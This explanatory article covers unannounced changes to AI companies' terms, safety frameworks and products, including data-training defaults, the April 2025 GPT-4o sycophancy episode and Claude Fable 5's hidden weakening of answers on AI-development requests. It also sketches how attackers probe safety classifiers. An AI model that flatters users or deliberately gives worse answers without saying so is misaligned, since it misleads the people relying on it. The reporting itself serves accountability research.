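# Quiet policy changes at AI companies and what they show about voluntary safety promises

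## What AI companies promise, and what makes a change quiet

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, mostly write their own rules. They publish contracts for their users, lists of forbidden uses, plans for testing their models for severe dangers, and pledges to governments. Between 2023 and 2026, outsiders found revisions to these documents, and some changes to the products themselves, that the companies had not announced or had announced in ways few people would notice. The companies later withdrew some of these changes. Critics take these episodes as a sign that companies weaken or drop safety promises that delay a launch, while the companies tend to call the changes updates or clarifications. Which view fits depends a good deal on what the company had promised and who could hold it to that promise.

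### The documents and who can enforce them

Terms of service are the contract a user accepts in order to use a product. They usually go together with a privacy policy, which covers what the company does with personal data. Anthropic's terms, for example, leave customers the rights to what they type and let them opt out of having it used to train models, as Anthropic sets out on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices. Either side can in principle enforce a contract, but the company drafts this one alone, and a user who dislikes a new version can do little except leave. Regulators have more leverage. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms, for giving users too little choice over their data. Meta appealed, but it also agreed to offer EU residents less-personalised advertising from January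 2026, according to Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*. (Open Terms Archive is a project that stores past versions of online terms.)

A usage policy binds customers instead of the company. It lists what they may not do with the company's models, and the company enforces it. Anthropic, for example, scans for violations with automated classifiers and can restrict or close accounts. A company can delete a prohibition without breaking a promise, because it never promised to keep the prohibition. Outsiders still treat these policies as promises, with some reason, because a published ban on military uses is the best public guide to what a company will refuse to sell.

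Safety frameworks are the most elaborate of these documents. A framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe dangers and responding to any it finds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that are meant to trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. All twelve provide for their own revision, so a company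 does not break its framework simply by rewriting it.

For most of this period, nobody outside the company could enforce a framework. That has partly changed with a California law known as SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and lets the state's attorney general act against those who don't. The duty is limited. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it." Anthropic now keeps two frameworks, one written for legal compliance and the older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Whether a commitment is legally binding can therefore depend on which document contains it.

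A system card, also called a model card, is the safety report a company publishes with a model. It describes what the model can do, its known limits and the results of safety tests. It is more a report than a promise, but outsiders can use it to check whether the company ran the tests its framework calls for, so people notice when a card comes late. Publishing one is voluntary except where the newer laws require it.

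Two sets of pledges to governments matter most here. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight. The companies would test systems before release, partly through independent experts, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would share information on risks, help outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways of marking AI-generated content and publish their systems' capabilities and limitations. They would also prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Outsiders can check whether a company tested a system before releasing it but can hardly check whether it "prioritised"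 a line of research, and that unevenness troubled the researchers who later scored the companies on these pledges. The pledges were non-binding, as the legal news service JD Supra noted at the time, and applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier in July 2023.

The other pledge dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised the British and South Korean governments to adopt what The Midas Project (2025) calls "red line" policies, in effect the safety frameworks described above. Four more companies have joined since, making twenty signatories, while METR counted twelve published frameworks. Neither government can penalise a company that falls short, so a signatory risks only embarrassment, and only if somebody is checking.

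### Compliance against speed

Suppose a company has promised that, before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model could help people make biological weapons. A new model is ready, but the test will take another three weeks because the outside experts who run it are busy, and a rival will release a comparable model next week. The company can wait while some of its customers try the rival's product, or it can release on time and admit that it broke its promise. It would be easier to decide that the new model is only an update of an older one that already passed, or to change "before release" to "around the time of release" and put the new wording online without comment.

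In the example, everyone sees a late launch, and it affects sales within weeks, but nobody notices a missing test unless they look for it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that the pressure to launch on time grows with the commercial stakes, even if nobody is negligent. A company that pauses loses ground to those that don't. This argument about incentives doesn't establish what any particular company did or why. Companies can also have honest reasons to rewrite a promise. Engineers may learn that a test measures the wrong thing, and a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 may make little sense for later systems.

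### Degrees of quietness

A quiet change is a change to a rule or product that the company doesn't tell the affected people about, or tells them about only in a way they are unlikely to notice. Some changes are quieter than others, and Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) is one attempt to grade them. It sorts policy updates affecting American users of YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mostly from the last five months of 2025, by how much warning users had, which channel the company used (a press release, an email, a notice in the app, the policy text alone, or nothing) and whether users could refuse. Of the fourteen updates, seven reached users only through the policy text or not at all, and only two came with an opt-out. These counts don't show how common each practice is, because the researchers picked examples to show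 the range. The grading is also tricky. One YouTube update is listed as having thirty days' notice or more, although the dates given for it are fifteen days apart.

Four degrees of quietness are enough to describe policy changes at AI companies. In the quietest, the company makes the change and says nothing. In March 2025 the Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed its 2023 White House pledges from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Silent rollouts, in which a product's behavior changes but its written rules don't, also belong here. They are harder to catch because there is no change in the text to find.

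A step up from that, the company publishes the new wording but does not point it out. In October 2025 YouTube dropped colloidal silver, a liquid sold as a health remedy, from the harmful substances listed in its community guidelines, and anyone who reread the guidelines could have seen the change. OpenAI's mission statement changed in a similar way. The company's tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025, gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely" that earlier filings had included. Fortune (2026) credits Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, with noticing first. Its article appeared in February 2026, about three months after the filing. The time between a change and its discovery by outsiders is the detection lag, and three months is probably not long for a change in a tax form.

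Sometimes a company describes a change without conveying its effect. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then rewrote the page, saying this made it "clearer" and "more readable", and removed that ban. The Intercept (2024), which reported the change, fairly calls the deletion unannounced. But a user who had read OpenAI's description would have thought nothing important had changed, which is arguably worse than having read nothing.

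A change is most open when the company tells people about it directly. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that when Anthropic began to train on users' conversations unless they switched the setting off, it emailed users about four weeks ahead and highlighted the main changes. Announcements of frameworks are harder to classify. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it announced the change in a post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which described "a sharper focus" and "stronger requirements". But a company summarising its own revision will naturally lead with the parts it is proud of, so a reader still has to compare the old text with the new one.

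### Quiet is not the same as harmful

The platform examples show that secrecy doesn't prove a change was bad for somebody. LinkedIn added a ban on political advertising to its community guidelines without notice, but the ban, whatever its merits, tightened the rules. Meta gave about ten weeks' warning, through a press release, emails and notices in the app, that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise content and advertising. Users could not opt out, and most would probably mind this change more than LinkedIn's, even though Meta disclosed it better.

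How a company disclosed a change is evidence of how candid it was and whether it expected objections. Finding out how the change affects people requires reading the policy text. Quietness is also harmful in itself, because people can't object to a rule they don't know about, and companies seldom reverse a change nobody has objected to.

### How outsiders find changes

Most discoveries of quiet changes begin with an old copy of a page. Open Terms Archive is a good example because its whole method is public. A contributor first writes a short entry giving a document's web address and the part of the page that holds the terms. Software then downloads the page several times a day, keeps the copy, and extracts the terms from it. It leaves out things like advertisements and navigation links, as well as details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links or dates like "two days ago."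 Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* explains that the software records a new version only if the remaining text differs from the last one. The original copies stay on file so that someone can correct a faulty extraction and rebuild the history.

Anyone can then compare two successive versions, with deleted words shown in red and additions in another colour. The differences can be as small as the one on the project's front page, where "may constitute" has become "are" in a Facebook clause on face-recognition data.

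The project's collection on generative AI covers 19 services and 55 documents. It lists the European Union and China as its jurisdictions, so it might miss wording that a company shows only to Americans. An archive of texts also can't show changes in how a model behaves. To detect those, researchers have to question the model repeatedly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that questions models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and tracks when they refuse to answer. They report that the system can detect unannounced changes in company policy.

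The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations of them. The Midas Project is an advocacy group as well as a monitor. It calls itself a watchdog, says that it works to "counter corporate propaganda", and accepts no direct corporate contributions from the companies it watches. Anyone with a saved copy of a policy can check the group's reports of deleted sentences, but its claims that a company broke its own rules usually depend on interpreting a disputed text, so the company's reply is also worth considering. Because the group looks for broken promises, it will find more of them than promises kept or strengthened, and any list of known cases will share that bias.

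Companies can make these changes easier to track. For example, Anthropic's Transparency Hub keeps archived versions of its page on voluntary commitments, going back to the first half of 2025.

### What a choice reveals

Economists use the term revealed preference for what an actor's choices show it to value when two of its aims conflict, as opposed to what it says it values. A shopper who could have afforded either of two baskets and took the first has shown a preference for it, whatever the shopper says in a survey. Everyone at the invented company with the unfinished test sincerely wants both safety and a timely launch, and they can support both without choosing until the two conflict. What the company does that week shows which it prefers.

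One choice may fit several motives. Anthropic may have deleted the White House pledges because it no longer cared about them, because it wanted to avoid friction with a new administration hostile to its predecessor's AI policy, or because someone was tidying an out-of-date page. Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, said afterwards that it still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. We can't tell from the deletion alone which explanation is right. Outsiders rarely know which options a company had, or whether the person who edited the page knew that it contained a promise.

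More facts about each case narrow the range of motives, even if they seldom leave only one. Five questions bring out most of what the public record can supply:

1. What did the company promise, in which kind of document, and to whom?
2. What exactly changed, in the wording or in the product?
3. How did the company disclose the change, and what explanation did it give then or later?
4. What competitive or legal event was near, such as a rival's launch, a large contract, a lawsuit or a new law?
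5. What did the company reverse, if anything, and how soon after people noticed?

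## Changes to terms on user data

Outsiders know more about quiet changes to data terms than about most other quiet policy changes, because web archives keep old privacy policies and users complain loudly when they think a company wants their files. But most of the complaints are about a few famous cases, which give little idea of how often or when companies rewrite their privacy policies.

### Counting the edits

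*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the first count of privacy policy changes across the AI industry. It covers 74 past versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents, such as help pages, from 11 companies in five countries, up to August 2025. The old versions came from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI accounts for 22 of the 74 versions and Anthropic for 13. Google and Meta have none, because their policies cover the whole company rather than its AI services specifically, and ByteDance has only one, so the evidence on change over time rests mainly on the other eight companies.

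To find the edits, the researchers split each version into sentences and set aside every sentence that reappeared unchanged in the next one. For each remaining old sentence, software picked the most similar unused sentence in the new version and scored the pair between 0 and 1. A pair scoring above 0.5 counted as a modification. Otherwise the old sentence counted as a deletion, and new sentences left without a match counted as additions. Two of the researchers then sorted each edit by subject, such as data collection or model training. They agreed on 92.8% of the edits before discussing the rest, though the task was made easier because most edits were additions that arrived in groups.

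Suppose a company's policy contains the sentence "We do not use your chats to train our models." In the next version, the company changes this to "We may use your chats to train our models." and adds "You can turn this off in settings." The scoring tool, which is part of Python's standard library, counts the characters in matching runs, doubles that number and divides it by the combined length of the old and new sentences. The old sentence has 45 characters and its replacement has 42. They share the first three characters and the last 36, so the score is 78 divided by 87, or about 0.90. The pair counts as a modification, which the annotators would probably file under model training. The sentence about settings matches nothing in the old version, so it counts as an addition.

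The company in the example has abandoned its promise, but the method records only one modified sentence with most of its text intact. It would record a corrected typo in much the same way. A sentence completely reworded without a change in meaning might score below 0.5 and count as two edits. The study's total of 3,463 edits therefore measures how much companies rewrote, not how much the changes mattered or whether they favoured users.

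Tao and colleagues quote some edits that weakened companies' commitments and others that strengthened them. Mistral, a French company, first promised to use "best practices" to filter personal information out of its data, then changed this to "good practices". OpenAI tightened its obligation by adding "only" to a sentence about when it stores personal information. Readers could easily have missed either edit. The policies average 3,346 words, about 50% longer than those of ordinary software in 2019, and in 2025 roughly three quarters of their sentences contained a vague word such as "might".

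### What happened around the edits

Tao and colleagues also compiled a timeline of 18 product launches and regulatory actions and looked for policy edits made near those dates. Companies often edited their policies around the time of a launch. In December 2023, for example, when Mistral launched a product, it replaced a statement that it did not collect private or customer data with a description of the data it collected.

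Edits also followed regulators' actions, usually after a delay. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and a month later OpenAI added an explanation of its legal grounds for using personal data. In August 2024 the Irish data regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' data to train the chatbot Grok. xAI, which makes Grok, added a section for European users nearly three months later. There was no visible surge in edits by American companies after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, perhaps because the order mostly concerned federal agencies.

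The study rightly calls these alignments correlations. Eighteen events in about three years is one every two months, so if they were evenly spaced, an edit made on any day would fall within a month of one. Matching each event to the company it concerned weakens this objection, but the study doesn't estimate how many edits would fall near an event by chance. Dates are also poor evidence of motive. A company that rewrites its policy in the week it launches a voice feature may be telling users about recordings the feature needs. It may also be using the opportunity to add permissions it already wanted.

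A privacy policy isn't always part of the contract that a user accepts. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the contracts for six chatbots (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) as they stood on 6 November 2025, from the standpoint of a consumer in the European Union. Two people independently filled in a 59-question form for each service. Their answers differed in 86 places, mostly because one had recorded something the other had not, and a colleague experienced in reading legal terms settled the differences.

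Under five of the six sets of terms, the company trains on what users type and on the chatbot's replies unless the user opts out. Google's terms didn't cover the matter, but earlier researchers had found the same arrangement in its privacy policy. All six companies promise 30 days' notice of new terms, which users must accept or stop using the service, but reserve the right to change the service itself without notice. All except DeepSeek forbid users to train models on the chatbot's output, so these companies keep a use of the conversations that they deny their customers. A snapshot from one day can't show how any company arrived at its terms, but training by default was clearly normal by late 2025.

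### Wording that companies withdrew

Zoom, the video-meeting company, had assured customers in general terms that they would have notice and choice about how it used their content. In March 2023 it revised its terms for people who sign up online. The new terms let it use customer content for many purposes, including machine learning, artificial intelligence and training, according to the passage quoted by the Mozilla Foundation (2023). Hardly anyone noticed until Sunday 6 August, when the technology site Stack Diary reported the change, according to The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback* (2023). By Monday Zoom had added a sentence promising not to train on audio, video or chat "without your consent".

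This did not satisfy David Brody, a lawyer at a civil rights group, who told The Record that consent can sometimes mean no more than accepting the terms of service. On 11 August Zoom removed the exception and ruled out all training on customer content. Its explanation also changed during the week. The product chief first said the company had meant to make clear that customers own their content. The chief executive, Eric Yuan, then called the March change a mistake and blamed an internal "process failure", according to Axios' *Zoom CEO admits mistake as terms-of-service changes raise AI fears* (2023).

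Zoom had a commercial reason to want broader rights. By August it had been running free trials of two AI features, a meeting summariser and a message drafter, for about two months, and rivals such as Microsoft and Otter were already using AI to transcribe meetings. The new terms came about three months before the features that might have needed them. That timing is consistent with preparing for a launch, though it doesn't rule out the process failure Yuan described.

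Zoom (2023) said that large customers and those in fields like health care and education have separate contracts, which the online terms did not affect, so the change missed some of the people with the most to lose. The reversal has also lasted. In January 2026, a copy of Zoom's terms (2023) on a British government procurement site was still the 11 August version, with the ban on training. But the section containing the ban also gives Zoom a perpetual licence to use customer content for running the service and several other purposes, and Brody had objected to a perpetual licence as well.

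The dispute at Adobe, which makes Photoshop, was partly about something the company had not changed. On 17 February 2024 Adobe revised its terms to say that it "may access your content through both automated and manual methods". Most customers learned of this only in early June, when a pop-up required them to accept the terms to keep using the software. The pop-up did not explain how or why Adobe looked at their work (Thacker, 2024, *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash*). Many artists already feared that generative AI would take their jobs, and some concluded that Adobe meant to train on their files.

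Adobe first replied on 6 June by comparing the old and new wording and explaining that it had added more human reviewers to its moderation process and wanted the terms to be clearer about this. Complaints continued, and on 10 June the company announced that it would add a promise not to train generative AI on customer content to the terms, to reassure people that it was legally bound by it. Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024) quotes the announcement. The new terms appeared on 18 June. Scott Belsky, the chief strategy officer, said Adobe had never planned to train on customers' work and needed access to it for tasks such as making thumbnails and keeping child abuse images off its servers. Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024) describes the earlier edits as largely unrelated to training. Some customers still cancelled. The day before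 the new terms came out, the US Justice Department sued Adobe for allegedly making subscriptions too hard to cancel.

The episode left customers with a firmer promise than they had before, but Adobe kept its other practices. By default it still analysed files stored in its cloud to improve products and make recommendations, and people who used its beta software could not opt out. It also continued to train on pictures sold through Adobe Stock, paying contributors a bonus but giving them no way to refuse. A promise in the terms is guaranteed only until Adobe replaces them. In October 2025, Adobe (2025) published new terms, with an explanatory video at the top, that replaced all earlier versions.

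SoundCloud, where musicians post their recordings, also changed its terms in February 2024, the same month the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies against quietly and retroactively loosening data terms. The new clause let the company use uploads to train AI, or as input to it, unless a separate agreement ruled this out. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for musicians' right to refuse AI training, drew attention to the clause in May 2025. SoundCloud replied that it had never trained AI models on artists' music and had meant the clause to cover uses such as recommendations and fraud detection.

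Within about a week SoundCloud's chief executive, Eliah Seton, conceded that the wording was too broad. The company would instead promise not to train generative models that imitate an artist's voice, music or likeness unless the artist opted in. Newton-Rex objected that this left room for models that compete with musicians without imitating any one of them. The company had withdrawn the broad permission but kept a narrower one. It also had some commercial interest in AI music, since later in 2024 it had begun to offer users other firms' AI music tools.

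WeTransfer, a Dutch service for sending large files, dropped a change to its terms before it took effect for existing users. The new terms, published in the summer of 2025 and due to apply to those users from 8 August, allowed the company to use customers' files to improve machine-learning models for content moderation. Users noticed in mid-July, many of them photographers, illustrators and film-makers who sent unpublished work through the service. Within days WeTransfer deleted the reference to machine learning. It said that it did not use AI on customers' files and had included the wording in case it later wanted AI to help find harmful content.

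### A new default at Anthropic

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on conversations with Claude, its consumer chatbot, only if the user had opted in. From 25 September, it could train on them unless the user had opted out. Anthropic emailed users about this in late August, so the change was not quiet in the ordinary sense, but some of its effects were easier to miss. Pandit and colleagues found that users who have opted out still give Anthropic a conversation for training when they rate an answer in it with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Wheeler also points out that the same revision added device location to the data Anthropic collects automatically.

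In its policy, Anthropic justified the new uses by its "legitimate interest" in making sure that advanced AI has a positive impact on society. Under European privacy law, a company needs a lawful ground for using personal data. Consent is one such ground. Legitimate interest is another, and it lets the company use the data without asking if the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its interest. Pandit and colleagues observe that replacing an opt-in with an opt-out moves a company from consent to legitimate interest. They add that European data protection authorities call for a proportionality assessment to justify this.

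The default setting probably matters more than whether users can change it. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users, of whom only 7% had opted out of training. If 7% of a service's million users changed the setting, whatever the default, the company could train on 70,000 people's conversations with training off by default and 930,000 people's with it on. Real users would not respond identically to both defaults, and an email that highlights the setting should raise the share who change it. Still, an opt-out is very unlikely to yield less data than an opt-in.

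Anthropic's rivals already trained on user conversations by default, so Anthropic gave up a protection that had set it apart and gained the kind of data they already had. That makes the change the clearest revealed preference of the five cases, since it shows that Anthropic valued the data more than the old default. It is harder to say why Anthropic wanted the data, because real conversations can help a company find safety problems as well as build a more marketable product. The new default was still in place when Pandit and colleagues examined the terms in November.

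### "Only the wording changed"

Zoom, Adobe, SoundCloud and WeTransfer all told critics, in some form, that they had not trained AI on customers' content and that the dispute was about wording. This explanation has considerable merit. Lawyers write broadly, partly to avoid revising a document for every new feature, and they borrow from one another. Tao and colleagues found that xAI and Alibaba had apparently adapted Anthropic's clause on user feedback with light edits. A broad permission may therefore reflect the template a company used more than any plan for the data.

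The speed of the retreats also supports the reply. A company already building a product on customers' recordings would have found it expensive to give up the right to use them within five days. A false denial would also have been risky, especially for Zoom, which was under a Federal Trade Commission order about its security practices. But this evidence doesn't verify the companies' denials, because outsiders can't see what goes into a training set.

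Zoom's own statements also show that it had changed its product as well as its terms. New features asked customers whether they would share content to improve Zoom's products and train its models, and several had agreed, according to Yuan's statement, reproduced in Washington State University's *Zoom Terms of Service Explained* (2023). Yuan added that Zoom had not yet trained on any of this content. By August, then, the company could already collect the material with permission, and when it gave up the idea it had to change both the product and the terms.

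The more serious problem with the reply is that it concerns the past, while terms of service govern what a company may do next. A user who uploads a song today under a broad, perpetual licence can't be sure that leaving next year will end that licence. If the company has no plans to use the permission, it loses nothing by giving it up, and users can fairly ask why it was included. WeTransfer's explanation was the frankest on this point, because it amounted to saying that the company wanted the right in case it later decided to use it.

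If the companies were not using the data, though, as they say, critics cannot conclude that they sacrificed their customers' privacy for a faster launch. They quietly claimed more rights than they needed and gave them up when people objected. That is a lesser fault, and because the companies gave up little, their reversals are poor evidence of how they would behave when they had a lot to lose.

### Did announced changes last longer?

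Only Anthropic told its users directly what would change before it changed, and only Anthropic kept the whole of its change.

| Company | Time from change to discovery | What the company gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Four to five months | Training on customer content | A perpetual licence for other purposes |
| Adobe | About three and a half months | Any right to train generative AI on customers' own files | Default analysis of files in its cloud, with an opt-out |
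| SoundCloud | About fifteen months | Training imitative models without an opt-in | Room for other uses of AI |
| WeTransfer | Found before it took effect for existing users | Machine-learning wording | A licence to run the service |
| Anthropic | None, since it announced the change | Nothing | Training unless the user opts out |

Five cases are too few to show that openness protects a change, and these five differ in other ways. Anthropic let users choose whether it trained on their data. Its main rivals already trained by default, so an annoyed customer had few better places to go. Disclosure worked against Adobe, whose new wording stood unchallenged for more than three months until the company's own pop-up drew attention to it. WeTransfer published its terms weeks before they applied to existing users and still had to back down.

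The causation may also run the other way, with announcements mostly reflecting how much a company wants a change. A company determined to train on its users' conversations has good reason to say so in advance, because people will eventually find the switch in their settings and regulators may ask about it. A company that has quietly added a permission it doesn't need has less reason to announce it, or to fight for it once somebody finds it.

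The only hidden changes in the table are ones that somebody noticed, such as those at Zoom, Adobe and SoundCloud. Tao and colleagues counted thousands of edits, and only a few caused a public dispute. Most of the others were presumably harmless, and they either still stand or were replaced by later edits that the companies chose to make. When these are included, hidden changes survive far more often than the famous cases suggest. A fair comparison would need to record, for every edit, whether it loosened a rule and how the company disclosed it.

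## Products changed without telling users

The disputes over Zoom, Adobe, SoundCloud and WeTransfer were about permissions that the companies say they never used. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic changed what a product did. Users had no old version to compare with the new one. They learned of the changes from odd behavior, a journalist's search or, in the most disputed case, a paragraph in a long safety report.

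### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

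OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the difference to be subtle, and its release notes gave little detail. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

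The company then tested the new version, which generally did well on prepared questions about maths, coding and conversation. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model too, and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discourage sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users.

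OpenAI's measurements of the model were good, but a few staff testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later said this was "the wrong call". The measurements were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. The tests were therefore likely to reward the fault that the training had introduced. For example, someone who describes a poor business plan and hears that it is brilliant may well click thumbs-up. The staff testers probably noticed a problem because they were judging the model by a different standard.

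This is OpenAI's own account, but it is unflattering enough to be fairly credible. The company promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics look good, to consider letting users opt in to a trial before some releases, and to announce even subtle updates.

### Shared chats that anyone could find

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a link to it. For a short time in 2025, the sharing window also had a checkbox that let search engines list the conversation. The magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations in Google results (The Washington Times, 2025). The conversations did not directly identify anyone, but several contained details that could help a reader work out who had written them (Fortune, 2025).

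OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations" and said it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* (2025) also quotes his defence that users had to pick a chat and then tick the box.

Of the four cases, this one is the hardest to call a quiet change. OpenAI told users what the box did as they decided whether to tick it, in words about web searches that most adults would understand. But Windows Central suggests that some people tick boxes out of habit without reading them, and someone sharing a chat with one friend has little reason to think about Google. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, treats the episode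 as a design failure, which fits the facts better than concealment does.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widely shared analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD. According to the analysis, from late February into early March Claude went from reading several files before it edited code to editing first, and then made more mistakes and needed more help from the user.

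In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March it lowered the tool's default "effort", which governs how long the model reasons before acting, from high to medium. Long reasoning had made the program seem frozen to some users and had used up their allowances. On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April it told the model to keep its final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic undid the three changes on 7, 10 and 20 April.

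Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a pop-up inside the tool and listed it in the changelog, the running record of updates. Many users still complained that the company had not highlighted the change, and most stayed on the new default. Some paying customers of Anthropic's other apps could not change the setting. In its account, Anthropic does not mention notifying users of the other two changes.

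Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet it made medium effort the default after its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence at that setting. Both statements can be true if "model" excludes the settings it runs with, and wanting a faster default is reasonable. But a developer whose tool has started making mistakes can't tell whether the model or its settings changed.

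Many users suspected Anthropic was short of computing power. Demand had soared, the service had suffered outages, and Anthropic had tightened usage limits at busy times. OpenAI's revenue chief made a similar argument in a leaked memo, though a competitor had an obvious motive to do so. Anthropic denied that it degrades models to cope with demand. Its reversal gives the denial some support, because it restored the default that used more computing power and then set an even higher one for its newest model. Its explanation is incomplete, since the first change on its list can't account for a decline that began in February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the analysis was wrong about some of its data because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. He also said that in early February the company had begun letting the model decide how much to reason.

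### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but has extra safeguards for the general public. The launch announcement listed three subjects that classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, would flag: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Flagged requests would go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time.

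Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a fourth subject that the announcement had left out. When someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as the software for training a large model across many machines or the design of AI chips, Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less well than it could. These limits would "not be visible to the user". According to the card, Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model read it, use "steering vectors" to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or fine-tune a small part of the model. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves much of it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes the company's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

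Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected could be much higher. If they sent 0.1% of all requests and received all the weakened answers, 30% of their requests would get a worse answer than the model could give. If they were heavy users who sent 3% of all requests, the share would be 1%. Either share could matter to a small lab that trains its own models, and the lab would not know which answers to distrust.

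#### Why Anthropic restricted these requests and hid it

Anthropic introduced the restriction for safety reasons. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although the company said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also hold back the people most willing to break the terms.

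Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. A hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, which let Anthropic "ship quickly with very few false positives", meaning few harmless requests caught by mistake.

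*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how such probing works. An attacker's software sends many versions of a forbidden request and uses each refusal as a hint for the next attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute had published a method of this kind that beat Anthropic's classifiers. If the model answers slightly worse instead of refusing, the attacker gets no clear hint. The essay also raises the objection that Anthropic did not hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse would seem more serious. The company's statement suggests this was because it had made those safeguards robust enough to show people but had not yet done the same for AI development.

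#### What the critics objected to

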